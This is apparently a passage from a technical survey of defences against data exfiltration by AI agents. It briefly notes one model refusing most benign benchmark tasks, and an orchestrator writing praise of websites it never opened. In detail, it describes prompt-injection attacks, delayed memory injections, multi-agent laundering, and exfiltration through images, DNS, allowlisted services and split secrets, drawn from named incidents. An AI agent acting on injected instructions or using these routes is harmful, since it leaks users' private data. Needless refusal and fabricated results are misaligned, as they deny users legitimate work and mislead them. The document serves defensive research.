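A personal assistant also needs to protect private data from people who ask for it politely. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, September 2026) tests this with three attacks that contain no injected commands.

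In their main example, Jane's assistant knows about Mark's mental health diagnosis, and Mark's former wife Emily wants to find out what it is. The assistant has strict instructions to check the identity of anyone who requests information and to ask for Mark's consent. Emily can get around them in three ways:

- She creates a shared document and asks Jane to fill in a section of professional notes. The assistant treats this as routine collaboration and writes down what it knows about Mark's health.
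- She makes a page that mixes true and invented claims about Mark and asks the assistant to tidy it up. The assistant deletes the false claims but refuses to touch the real ones, which shows Emily which they are.
- She makes the request through one channel and arranges for the answer to appear in another, so that the assistant doesn't connect the two.

With these instructions in place, the three attacks extracted between 43.8% and 75.6% of the private items. Earlier attacks, which relied on false urgency and impersonation, had extracted at most 3.0%. The consent procedure was sound, but it started only when the model detected a request for information, and Emily's requests didn't look like requests for information.

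Shim and colleagues' defence, FlowSeal, moves that recognition from the model to ordinary code. It gives each private record a label naming its owner, based on where the record came from. The code intercepts every attempt to write or share something, works out who could see the result and checks the labels. This check runs even if the model misunderstands what Emily wants.

Blocking everything the assistant wrote after reading Mark's record would be over-tainting again, so FlowSeal allows some declassification. When the labels raise a concern, a separate model call compares the proposed output with the protected records to check whether the output would reveal any of them. This call doesn't include the conversation with Emily, so her framing of the task can't influence it directly.

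FlowSeal cut leakage in the shared-document attack from 52.2% to 0.5%. Across eight attacks, between 0% and 3.3% of private items leaked with FlowSeal in place. The assistant with FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. In a trial with live Gmail and Notion accounts, the tidying attack extracted 34.7% of items from an assistant with a prompt-based defence and none from one with FlowSeal.

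The model call that approves releases is the weakest part of the design because no theorem covers its judgement. It may also process text that Emily wrote, since some of it remains on a tidied page. Shim and colleagues excluded prompt injection from their threat model, so they did not test whether a command hidden on the page could cause this second model to approve a leak.

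## Messages between agents and stored memory

A label protects the user only while it stays attached to the data. Most of the systems described so far track labels within one agent during one task, but an assistant may consist of several agents and keep notes for months.

Suppose a stranger emails the user to propose a meeting and includes a description for the calendar entry. The description includes an instruction for the assistant to send the user's latest sales notes to an outside address the day before the meeting. The mail agent treats the description as untrusted, keeps it in an opaque variable and saves it to the calendar without following the instruction. A week later, the user asks for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, and a calendar agent opens the entry. The entry lists the user's assistant as its creator and doesn't mention the stranger, so an agent that trusts the user's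 calendar will treat the instruction as if the user had written it.

The same thing can happen within seconds if the mail agent puts the description into a message to the calendar agent.

### Data in, instructions out

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the problem with three agents that each ran CaMeL. An orchestrator received the user's request and could call two others, one that read a database and one that sent emails and Slack messages. The user asked the orchestrator to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing all job applicants. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

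The database agent and the orchestrator both followed their plans, because neither planner saw the data. The orchestrator then pasted the summary, which contained the attacker's instruction, into its request to the notification agent. An agent called in this way treats its caller as its user, so the notification agent's planner treated the instruction as part of a trusted request and wrote a plan with an extra step to email the attacker. The system as a whole lacked control-flow integrity even though each agent had it. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

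They also prove that the problem is general for agents arranged in a tree, where each agent except the top one has a single parent that calls it like a tool. Take any such system with at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data. The agent with that tool has either a child or a parent:

- If it has a child, some request will make it use the tool and put the result into an instruction to the child.
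- If it has a parent, it can return the result to the parent, which can put it into its next instruction to the same agent.

In both cases, untrusted data reaches a planner. The proof assumes that the agents are flexible enough for some request to produce each of these plans, which seems reasonable for a general assistant. The proof shows that such requests exist, but not how common they are.

Protecting each agent separately still stops some attacks. In an earlier attack called OMNI-Leak, hostile public data makes a database agent also read a private database. When every agent ran CaMeL, the attack failed in all five trials, because it depended on changing the plan of the agent that read the data, which CaMeL prevents.

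### Two channels between agents

The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each call to another agent into an instruction and a set of opaque variables. The mail agent's call about the meeting might look like this:

```
calendar_agent(
    message="Create an event from the details provided",
    variables={"time": time, "description": description},
)
```

Only `message` may carry instructions. The calendar agent's planner reads it and writes a plan that fetches the variables by name while the plan runs, so the planner never sees the stranger's description. The interpreter enforces two properties:

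- Instruction-channel integrity means that `message` must not depend on the output of any tool.
- Cross-agent provenance preservation means that the values in `variables` keep their tags when they pass from one agent to another.

The first property is enough for control-flow integrity across the whole tree. Every planner receives only trusted text, so no plan is based on untrusted data. Replacing each call to a child with the child's plan, all the way down the tree, gives one large plan that untrusted data cannot extend. The second property lets policies work across agents. Without it, a policy could not check whether the description came from a stranger once the calendar agent had it.

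Peters-Gill and colleagues concede that branch steering is still possible. A parent agent may choose between two prepared instructions based on a value that a tool returns, so an attacker who controls the value chooses the instruction. Such steering leaves control-flow integrity intact, but it would violate the noninterference property that Garby and colleagues proved for LLMbda. As with a single agent, the user is safe only if every branch is acceptable.

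The software also has a gap that is excluded by assumption in the argument. It inherits CaMeL's interpreter, so the skipped-branch flaw that Garby and colleagues found could let untrusted data influence an instruction undetected. It doesn't retry failed plans, so it avoids the leak through CaMeL's retry loop.

### Nine attacks and a larger bill

To test multi-CaMeL, the researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among two to four specialised agents in each simulated workplace and added an orchestrator. They ran 949 attacks against each of five models, with CaMeL's policies off:

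| Model | Attacks that succeed: no CaMeL / CaMeL in each agent / multi-CaMeL | Tasks completed without attacks: no CaMeL / CaMeL in each agent / multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% / 0% / 0% | 91.1% / 84.4% / 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% / 0% / 0% | 86.6% / 73.2% / 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% / 0.5% / 0% | 78.4% / 38.1% / 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% / 0.4% / 0% | 76.3% / 42.3% / 26.8% |
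| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% / 0% / 0% | 27.8% / 13.4% / 7.2% |

The task scores for Claude Fable 5 cover only 45 of the 97 tasks, because it refused the rest even with no attack present.

CaMeL in each agent already stopped nearly every attack. The percentages imply about nine successful attacks in 4,745 runs, all by boundary laundering, and multi-CaMeL stopped those too. That is little evidence for comparing the two, and the benchmark's attacks were not written to cross from one agent to another. An attacker who knew how the agents were connected would presumably do better against separately protected agents. The argument about plans is a stronger case for multi-CaMeL.

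Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the extra loss of usefulness as modest. This is fair for the two strongest models and for a second benchmark, on industrial maintenance tasks, where multi-CaMeL completed an average of 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks than CaMeL running separately in each agent. In the table, though, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed over a third fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL than with separate CaMeL.

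A completed task can also have unreliable results. In one run that the paper presents as a success, the user asked for feedback on two people's websites. The orchestrator wrote finished compliments on both sites into its plan, including praise for the "clean design" of one, before any agent had opened a page. In other runs, an agent that couldn't find data for the requested dates returned data for different ones, and its parent agent's fixed plan used that data anyway.

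The guarantee covers only agents that call one another in a tree. Agents that share a message queue or a notes file have no single call at which an interpreter could check the instruction. Even when an agent only remembers its earlier conversations, an old answer based on untrusted data could become part of the background to a new caller's request. This is the most important gap for the calendar entry, because the two agents act a week apart and are connected only by the calendar.

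### Injections that wait

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, study assistants, such as OpenClaw, that run continuously under their owner's identity. In what they call a sleeper channel, outside text enters through one route, survives in storage and takes effect later, when the attacker is no longer involved. The text may survive as a memory, a skill the agent wrote for itself, a changed file or a scheduled job. It may take effect through a different route or outside the agent, as when the computer's scheduler runs a job that no model examines at the time.

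In the paper's main example, an email recommends a daily health check for the computer and gives a web address for its reports. The assistant saves a summary of the email, including the address. Days later, the owner asks it to set up the health check from the email, and it creates a scheduled job that sends reports to the attacker. This is a delayed confused deputy attack, because only the owner may create scheduled jobs and the software treats this one as the owner's.

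An attack of this kind must first be stored and then take effect. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *After the Attacker Leaves*, measured these stages separately for 66 delayed attacks on each of five models. Some went into a memory file, and others into a list of tasks that the agent checks regularly while the user is away.

Models differed widely at the first stage. GPT-5.4 stored 3.3% of the attacks aimed at the task list, while Qwen3-235B stored 93.3%. The second stage offered much less protection. Once an attack was on the task list, it took effect at least 89% of the time on every model. Attacks in the memory file took effect 79% to 100% of the time on four models and 44% of the time on GLM-5, which often asked for confirmation before contacting an unfamiliar address. The attacks did not become less effective over five later sessions, because each session began with the same unchanged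 file.

The agent software is partly responsible for these high rates. It puts the memory file in the system prompt, the developer's part of the model's input, with an instruction to apply saved preferences "as standing instructions, no confirmation needed". The stranger's text therefore reaches the model as an instruction to follow.

Xu and colleagues wrapped stored text in a marker labeling it as untrusted. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, this cut the share of attacks stored from 16.7% to 3.0%, but the two attacks that were still stored both took effect. They also told agents to feel free to edit their own memory and challenge suspicious entries, but no agent corrected or deleted anything. They conclude that the protection probably has to come from outside the text the model reads.

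Their memory figures are an upper limit for everyday use, since each follow-up request was on the same subject as the stored attack. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured how much the subject matters by planting false memories about a user's preferences and then giving agents new tasks. The assistant retrieved the false memory in 94% to 98% of related tasks, but in only 13% to 18% of unrelated ones. When the memory was retrieved in a related task, the agents acted on it 60% to 89% of the time.

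The same researchers found that careful prompts can keep false memories out, but not reliably. With one optimised prompt, Kimi K2.6 stored 6.2% of the false memories, but this rose to 64.6% once the attacker adapted to the prompt.

### Checking origins before an action runs

Maloyan and Namiot propose a gate, written in ordinary code, that checks where stored content came from. When a message arrives, the software that receives it adds a tag with the channel, the sender and the device. The model cannot edit this tag. Tags combine as in Denning's model, so a summary inherits the tags of all its sources.

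Before a consequential action α, the gate collects the tags of everything that has been in the model's context during the session. Call this set Π(α), and let *T* be the set of sources that the owner trusts. The gate allows α only if

Π(α) ⊆ *T*, or the owner has approved exactly this action.

The gate blocks a tool call if any item has no known origin. The text of the call also counts as an item, and it inherits the tags of everything the model has seen. Otherwise a model could remove the sender's tag by rewording the note. In the health-check example, the saved summary still carries the email sender's tag, so the gate blocks the scheduled job even though the owner asked for it.

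The owner can approve the job from a separate device that the model can't send anything to. The approval covers one exact action, including the web address, and it expires and can be used only once. This lets the owner see the address, although people may not read a long request closely.

Maloyan and Namiot prove that every action the gate allows has either only trusted sources or an approval of this kind. The proof rests on seven assumptions:

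1. Every read and write passes through one of ten checkpoints.
2. Only the receiving software sets the original tags.
3. The system can list everything that influenced an action, and refuses the action if it can't.
4. Approvals arrive only through the separate device.
5. Nobody can forge an approval.
6. Nobody can use an approval twice.
7. Two different actions never produce the same digital fingerprint, the short code that ties an approval to its action.

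The first is probably the hardest to satisfy. A skill can bypass the gate by writing to a file without passing a checkpoint, unless something else confines it.

The evidence so far is slight. The researchers gave a model the saved note, OpenClaw's standard warning about untrusted content and the owner's request. In 19 of 20 trials, the model created the job with the attacker's address, and in the remaining trial it returned nothing useful. A two-step version had the same result in 7 of 10 trials. These results show that a warning in the prompt doesn't prevent the attack, but the owner had asked for that job, so a model could hardly be expected to refuse.

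The gate has passed 42 software tests: 23 check its decision rules, 13 check that OpenClaw's code matches the researchers' description, and six run the gate in simplified versions of the agent software. It blocked the health-check job and allowed a job that came only from the owner. The researchers have built only five of the ten checkpoints, and these tests don't measure how the gate performs with a live model or how much ordinary work it blocks. They have published a plan for a proper study, with at least 200 runs per condition and 50 harmless tasks, but Xu and colleagues still described the study as planned in October 2026.

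The missing figure for harmless tasks matters because the gate counts everything in the session. After one email from a stranger, every later message or scheduled job would need the owner's approval. This is over-tainting again, and it would soon lead to approval fatigue.

### What a label must record

Summarising a hostile document can remove all visible signs of an attack. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that filters on incoming text don't protect the later step of saving the summary to memory, because the suspicious wording has gone by then. A survey, *Always-On Agents* (2026), finds that the record of sources is usually the first thing lost when an agent condenses its memory, as many episodes with known sources are merged into one statement that cites none.

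Ouyang and Hou (2026) explain in *MemLineage* that when an agent summarises a stranger's document, a digital signature correctly shows that the agent wrote the summary, but not that the content came from a stranger. Their system therefore also records each entry's trust level and the earlier entries it was derived from. In their test, an agent summarised an outside document in one session and recalled only the summary in the next. Without a defence, GPT-5.3 Codex tried to send an email prompted by the document in 5 of 20 trials. With the record of sources, the system let no such email through in 20 trials.

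Other designs add more fields. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) proposes linking each memory to the user's request and the tool call that produced it, so that an operator who discovers a compromised session can quarantine everything it wrote. *PerMIT* records which tool the user confirmed a value for, so confirming an address for a calendar invitation doesn't also approve it for a payment. When the user confirms an untrusted value, the system makes a new, trusted copy and never changes the label on a stored item.

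For the stranger's meeting, a sufficient label on the description would record:

- the sender of the original email, as established by the mail server;
- the message from which the mail agent took the text;
- that the text is untrusted, and who may read it;
- that the user approved the meeting, if so, but not the instruction in its description.

Each memory entry needs its own label, because a single label for the whole memory would bring back over-tainting, as *AgentKernel* (2026) notes. The labels also have to persist between sessions. Cai and colleagues' tracking system saves them when a session ends and reloads them when the next one starts.

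### When the label is lost

If data loses its label, treating it as trusted is dangerous. Even in CaMeL, where the planner would not read the calendar entry's description, a policy that checks who created the entry would identify the user's own assistant as the creator and might let the description through.

MemLineage can lose an untrusted label over repeated summaries. To avoid marking too much text as untrusted, it can have a model estimate how strongly each earlier entry influenced a new one, on a scale from 0 to 1. It passes on the untrusted label only if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Ouyang and Hou work through a case in which the estimate starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each further summary, giving 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.30, the label survives four summaries and disappears at the fifth, after which the system treats the text as trusted. An attacker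 could aim for a long chain of summaries, or for a summary that omits its source.

A stricter setting refuses sensitive actions based on a memory with no recorded source. This includes actions based on a reminder the user saved directly, unless the user confirms it or the reminder has a trusted source on record. The system can instead count every retrieved entry as a full influence and then check each part of an action separately. In 13 scripted actions that mixed trusted and untrusted material, a rule that blocked any mixed context allowed none. Checking each value separately blocked every attacker's value and allowed nine of the actions to proceed, in some cases by replacing a false payee or amount with the one from a trusted bill. These tests confirm that the mechanism works as designed, but they don't measure how often a trusted value would be available in real tasks.

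The model that summarises the data shouldn't be able to remove the label either. In *SafeFlow* (2026), labels follow data through messages between agents and retrievals from memory. A model's explanation can serve as evidence about the data but cannot remove the label. An action that the label would block is allowed only if an explicit rule confirms that the task requires it and that the destination is authorised.

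Labels also help clean up after an attack. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends giving agent memory a version history, expiry dates and a way to restore earlier versions. It warns that tamper-evident storage can show that an entry has changed but not that its content is harmful. Deleting the stranger's email would leave the calendar entry in place, along with any summary that drew on it. If each of these is labeled with its source, the system can find and remove them too.

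## Limiting where an agent can send data

Even if a label goes missing and the model obeys the attacker, the attacker still has to get the stolen mail out of the system. A designer can close the ways out, known as egress routes, without knowing what the attacker wrote. Outside communication is generally the easiest of the three conditions for data theft to remove, according to Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, a running collection of notes on such attacks. But several well-known products with such limits still leaked data, usually because the limit covered one route and the attacker found another.

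### Six routes and their controls

Tool calls are the most direct route. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, describes an agent that read incoming email and could search a company's customer records. An attacker wrote to it, and it mailed back dozens of full records with no human involved. The other routes are easier to overlook:

| Route | What carries the data | Control that closes it |
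|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, such as sending email | The message or attachment | A fixed list of recipients, or the user's approval |
| Links the user may click | The web address | Removing links to unapproved sites |
| Images the browser fetches automatically | The image's web address | No automatic images, or a content security policy |
| Web requests the agent makes | The web address or an uploaded file | A network sandbox with a list of allowed destinations |
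| Name lookups | The name of the site | A sandbox that looks up only approved names |
| Writes to shared documents | The text of the document | A check on who can read it, or the user's approval |

The image route is called a zero-click attack because the user doesn't have to click anything. Many assistants write their replies in Markdown, a simple notation that can embed an image by giving its web address. An injected instruction makes the model include an image whose address leads to the attacker's server and ends with the contents of a private email. The user's browser requests the image to display it, and the attacker's server records the full address. The security company Zenity noted that the technique was still relevant after more than two years.

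Refusing to display images closes the route completely. A less drastic option is a content security policy, which lists the sites from which a website's pages may load images and other material. The website sends this list to the browser, which enforces it, so fooling the model doesn't help the attacker. A third option is to edit the reply before it reaches the browser. Salesforce, for example, replaces untrusted web addresses with a placeholder. The security company PromptArmor explains that this leaves the browser with no image to request and the user with no link to click.

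A link normally sends data only when a user clicks it, but other software may open it first. Chat services such as Slack fetch the links in a message to build previews, which makes a link as dangerous as an image, since both then load without a click.

A content security policy restricts only the browser. If the agent can open web pages itself or run code, the designer also needs a network sandbox, an isolated computer whose outgoing traffic passes through a filter. The filter usually blocks all traffic except to destinations on an allowlist.

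Even a blocked request can leak data if the filter acts too late. Before a computer can contact a site, it asks the domain name system (DNS) for the site's numerical address. That query eventually reaches a server run by whoever owns the domain, so an attacker who owns a domain can read any text the agent adds to the front of the domain name, even if the agent never connects to the site. The sandbox has to check the name before looking it up.

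Approval has a similar timing problem. *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* (Antipov, 2026) mentions a flaw in the programming tool Kiro that could send working data to an attacker before the user pressed the permission button.

### Allowed sites that led elsewhere

EchoLeak was a zero-click attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on a user's mail, files and chats. Aim Labs, a security research group, published it in June 2025. The attacker only had to send the user an email. Microsoft had several safeguards in place, and the case study *EchoLeak* (2025) describes how each one failed:

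- A classifier looked for injected instructions, but the attacker's email seemed harmless.
- A filter removed suspicious links, but it didn't recognise a less common way of writing a link in Markdown. At this point, the attack still needed the user to click.
- A content security policy blocked images from unapproved domains, so replacing the link with an image failed at first. But the approved list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any web address it received. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker.

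The browser enforced its policy correctly, because the request went to an approved Microsoft domain, but the policy could not control what Teams did next.

Microsoft fixed the flaw, which had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. According to SC Media, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it and that users didn't need to do anything. In July, Microsoft (2025) listed "deterministic blocking of known data exfiltration methods" among its defences, alongside data governance and user consent. This blocking doesn't depend on a model's judgement, but it stops only the methods Microsoft already knows about.

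A Salesforce content security policy failed because it still listed a domain whose registration had expired. The policy covered Agentforce, the company's platform for AI agents, which works with customer records. Salesforce also offers a public web form that adds sales enquiries to those records. In an attack called ForcedLeak, which researchers disclosed in September 2025, a stranger put instructions in the form and an employee later asked the agent about the enquiry. The researchers had registered the expired domain and received the data there. Salesforce corrected the policy and added Trusted URLs, an allowlist of web addresses that its agents may produce. A statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025) describes the allowlist as a "defense-in-depth control" for use after an injection has succeeded.

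### Allowed sites that anyone can use

In November 2025, PromptArmor showed that an attack on Google's programming tool Antigravity could send data out through an approved site. According to Willison, the tool's browser could visit only approved domains, but the default list included a public service that lets anyone create a page and see every request sent to it.

PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes an attack on the email program Superhuman that closely matches the running example of the email assistant. The user asks for a summary of recent mail, and one of the messages contains an injection. The user doesn't have to open that message for the attack to work.

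Superhuman's content security policy would have blocked an image from the attacker's own site, but it allowed images from docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms. Anyone can make a Google Form, and the form accepts answers written into a web address. The injection made the assistant put the contents of other emails into such an address and present it as an image. When the browser tried to load the image, it submitted the emails to the attacker's form. One reply could leak several complete emails, including financial, legal and medical information, or parts of more than 40 emails.

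The assistant could also open web pages to answer questions, with no restriction on their destinations. An injection could use this second route to make it send mail to any site without using Google. Correcting the image policy would have left that route open.

PromptArmor reported the first flaws on the night of Friday, December 5, 2025. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features on Monday and released the first fix on Tuesday. It continued releasing fixes until January 11, 2026, the day before the two companies made the attack public.

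Two days later, PromptArmor published an attack on Claude Cowork, which Anthropic had just released as a research preview. Cowork is an agent for office work that can read folders on the user's computer. It runs code in a virtual machine that blocks connections to almost all domains, but the allowlist included Anthropic's own API, which accepts file uploads.

In PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a user connects a folder of confidential property documents and uploads a file of instructions they found online. Hidden text in the file contains the attacker's Anthropic access key. Cowork follows the hidden text and uses the key to upload a loan document to the attacker's account. No step requires the user's approval. The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, a small model, but a related attack worked against Claude Opus 4.5, which was known to resist injections better.

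The researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the underlying weakness in Claude's coding environment. PromptArmor says Anthropic acknowledged the weakness but did not fix it. After the Cowork disclosure, TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reported that Anthropic was updating the virtual machine to restrict access to files.

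### Routes that the rules left open

In May 2026, researchers found a way to get files out of Microsoft's Copilot Cowork by having the agent email only its own user. The agent could send these emails without approval, and Willison notes that they could contain images from outside sites. An injected agent could therefore put stolen data in an image's address, and the data would leave when the user opened the email. The data could include OneDrive download links that work without a login, so a short web address was enough to give the attacker a whole file.

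Anthropic lets Claude's web-reading tool open an address only if that exact address has already appeared somewhere acceptable, such as in the user's message or a search result. The model therefore can't send out private data by opening a new address that contains it. This blocks the usual attack on any domain, without using a list of domains.

In July 2026, Ayush Paul found a way around the rule. The tool could also open links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet, each leading to another page of the same kind, and told Claude that it had to spell out the user's name to find their profile. The site supplied every address, but the order in which Claude opened them revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Each choice among 26 links reveals one letter, or up to 4.7 bits, so an eight-letter name needs only eight requests. Anthropic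 said it had already found the problem internally, and it stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

Willison pointed out another gap in the version for developers when it came out in September 2025. That version accepts any address in a "user message", but many applications paste emails or web pages into those messages, so an address supplied by a stranger is treated as if it came from the user.

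Atlassian's agent Rovo, which works with the company's project-tracking and document software, had a simpler fault. In August 2026, PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* showed that when an organisation switched off web search for all its users, Rovo lost its search tool but kept the tool for opening search results. That tool would open any address, including one the agent had just built from private data.

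In the demonstration, a user uploads a guide to organising project tickets and asks Rovo to apply it. Hidden text in the guide makes Rovo send tickets and internal documents to the attacker's site. If the user reopens the conversation later, they see sensible suggestions about the tickets and no sign of the theft. Rovo also displayed images from the web, which gave an attacker a second way to get data out.

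PromptArmor reported the flaws on May 23. Atlassian assigned a case number, then stopped replying. After more than two months, PromptArmor published its findings while Rovo was still vulnerable. An administrator who had turned off web search could reasonably have assumed that Rovo couldn't contact outside sites.

### Getting past Salesforce's address filter

Researchers got around Salesforce's Trusted URLs about a year after it was introduced. On September 24, 2026, Zenity Labs disclosed SalesBleed, a set of attacks that began, like ForcedLeak, with a stranger filling in the public enquiry form. The resulting record could go unnoticed until an employee asked Agentforce to process it, and each later request gave the injection another chance to work. The agent could also read customer accounts, so an attacker could use the injected text to request much more data than the enquiry contained.

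*Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the attack used name lookups to evade the Trusted URLs filter. Antipov adds that the filter mishandled certain domain endings and special character sequences, so an unapproved address could get through. Agentforce then produced an image whose address contained company names, deal sizes and email addresses.

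Agentforce could show the employee a message that security policy had blocked the content, even though the data had already been sent. A DNS lookup would explain this well. If the stolen data is part of the site's domain name, the browser sends it out when it looks up the name, so blocking the image afterwards doesn't prevent the leak.

The researchers also got data out through Slack, whose automatic previews contacted the attacker's server as soon as a link appeared in a message. In a third attack, the injected agent posted phishing messages in a company's Slack discussions without needing approval. The messages didn't clearly show who had started them, and colleagues might well have trusted a message from their own company's agent.

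Zenity reported the flaws on June 1. Salesforce fixed the address filter on August 18, and Zenity confirmed the fix the next day. According to 三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, Zenity confirmed on August 20 that Slack messages now identified the person behind them, and on September 21 that posting required the user's approval. 三村 found no public evidence that anyone had used the attacks against real customers.

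The filter was a reasonable idea, but its implementation was faulty. It had to interpret each web address exactly as the browser would, so attackers only needed to find one kind of address that the two interpreted differently. A sandbox can avoid this mismatch by using the same software to check the address and make the connection.

### Approving recipients instead of domains

An agent that can only send data to approved domains can still leak it to strangers if anyone can open an account on one of them. Both docs.google.com and Anthropic's API allow this, even though Google and Anthropic run them. A domain name identifies the company that runs the servers, but the user needs to know who can read the data.

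The cases suggest testing every site on an allowlist for whether an outsider can get it to store or forward data and then read that data. A site can fail this test because it offers accounts, public forms or request logs, because it fetches other addresses on demand, or because its domain registration has lapsed and someone else can buy it. Most large online services fail for at least one of these reasons. Willison calls it "a tricky proposition" to find domains that nobody can use for exfiltration.

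One remedy is to control which account receives the data. Cowork's filter checked the domain but ignored the access key. The designer could instead keep all keys out of the virtual machine and send its traffic through a proxy, a separate program that removes any key in the request and adds the user's own. An injected agent could still upload the loan document, but the document would go to the user's account, where the attacker couldn't read it.

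This works only if the key determines where the data goes. Anyone can submit an answer to a public Google form, and the form's address determines who receives it. If the attacker owns the form, adding the user's login to the request would still deliver the emails to the attacker. For such services, the proxy has to approve individual forms or documents, or the designer can replace general web access with a narrow tool such as "save to my folder". If the agent can also share that folder with a stranger, sharing has to be subject to the same limits as sending.

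The confidentiality policy in Fides can express the whole requirement if the system knows who can read data sent to each destination. The agent could then save a password-reset email in the user's private folder but not submit it to a stranger's form. A domain allowlist couldn't make this distinction if both destinations were on the same domain. When the system can't tell who will read the data, it should treat the destination as public.

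The rule also covers writes to shared documents, where the agent's tool call may look like ordinary editing. Shim and colleagues' FlowSeal already works this way. Cyber Security News reports that a commercial product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, works with sensitivity labels and Microsoft's data loss prevention policies.

An allowlist of domains takes less work than labels and is still useful as a second barrier. With one in place, an attacker has to find a weakness in one of the few allowed sites instead of just setting up a server.

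Microsoft advises designers to give agents only the privileges they need, only for as long as they need them, and to treat human approval as the last line of defence. Willison recommends that any access keys a programming agent can see belong to test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a stolen key is worth less.

### Silent Egress

Most of these cases are demonstrations against one product, so they show that a leak is possible but not how often it would happen. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, February 2026), a study by eBay researchers, measured leak rates in a controlled setting.

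The researchers built an agent that automatically fetched a preview of any web page the user mentioned and added it to the model's input. That input also contained a secret, such as an access key, and the agent had a tool for making web requests. The user always asked for a summary of a malicious page, which contained an instruction to "verify" the model's connection by sending the secret to the attacker's server. They recorded the network traffic, so they could see what left the system regardless of what the agent told the user.

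They varied three things about the attack:

- where the instruction appeared: the page's title, its description for search engines, its body or the text of a link;
- whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects;
- whether the agent had to send the secret whole or in four pieces.

This gave 16 combinations, each run 30 times. In 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%), the agent contacted the attacker's server. It never did so in 120 runs with harmless pages. The position of the instruction and the use of redirects made little difference when the agent had to send the secret in one piece.

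In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer to the user was harmless, so a safety test that inspected only the agent's answers would have missed nearly all of them.

The leak rate is weak evidence about current products. The model was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, with the secret in plain view and almost no instructions about security. Lan and colleagues argue that more capable models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. The low success rates per attempt in the Gray Swan competition suggest that this hasn't been the general pattern since.

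The comparison of defences is more useful. Lan and colleagues ran each one 30 times against an instruction in the body of the page:

| Defence | Runs in which the model tried to send data | Runs in which data left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Marking off the page with delimiters | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and delimiters | 56.7% | 56.7% |
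| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0% | 0% |

With the allowlist, the model followed the attacker's instructions every time, but no data left. This is the clearest example of what an outbound limit can do. It was also an easy test, since the researchers chose an attacker's domain that was clearly outside the list. They warn that an attacker could use a compromised site or a redirect from a trusted one. The test of the filter for suspicious addresses was even easier, because the filter blocked words such as "collect" that an attacker could avoid.

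The last two rows are hard to interpret. A filter that inspects requests after the model has written them shouldn't change the rate of attempts, yet that rate fell from 100% to 23.3% and to zero. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided random-looking text while the filter was active, but they don't explain how the filter could have affected what the model wrote. Some other difference between the runs seems more likely, so these two zeros are poor evidence that the filters work.

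### Why small pieces get past a filter

The content filters were tested only on whole secrets, and an attacker can avoid them by splitting a secret into pieces. For example, an agent could send a 20-character access key in five requests of four characters each, and the attacker's server could put the pieces back together.

A filter that looks for the complete key never sees it. A filter that looks for words such as "password" finds only fragments of words. The filter for random-looking text fails for a mathematical reason. It measures a text's Shannon entropy, which is higher when the text uses many different characters about equally often:

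*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the text made up of character *i*. A text of *n* characters has the highest possible entropy when all its characters are different, and then *H* = log₂ *n*. Lan and colleagues' filter blocks values longer than ten characters whose entropy is above 4.0. But log₂ 16 = 4, so no text of 16 characters or fewer can exceed the threshold, however random it is. A piece of four characters reaches 2.0 at most. Lowering the threshold to catch such pieces would block most ordinary words.

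Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable, probably because a small model struggles to keep track of several requests. The agent contacted the attacker in about 99% of runs with a whole secret and 77% of runs with a split one. Lan and colleagues don't report how often all four pieces arrived, so the share of secrets the attacker could fully reconstruct is unknown.

They report that sensitive data appeared in the first request in 96.7% of runs with a whole secret and 26.3% of runs with a split one, which they present as a 73% reduction in visible leakage. This figure is doubtful. Their definition counts any fragment as leakage, so including more requests can't lower the rate, yet the rate they give for split secrets is lower for the first three requests (15.8%) than for the first one alone. Their measurement must have differed from their definition. The argument about short pieces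 doesn't depend on these numbers.

Splitting a key doesn't defeat provenance tracking, because every piece inherits the key's label. The system uses that label to block even the first four characters of a 20-character key, without having to recognise them as part of a key.

Lan and colleagues propose using integrity labels to identify network requests that an untrusted page has influenced. The system would then block such a request, ask the user about it, or record it for later inspection. This would catch even a harmless-looking fragment of data, because the page caused the agent to send it.

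They didn't build or test this system. Over-tainting would be a problem because, after reading one page, a research agent couldn't open the next without permission. Confidentiality labels have the same problem once the model has read the key. A proxy can avoid this by keeping the key out of the model's input and adding it to approved requests.

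## Hidden channels and how much they can carry

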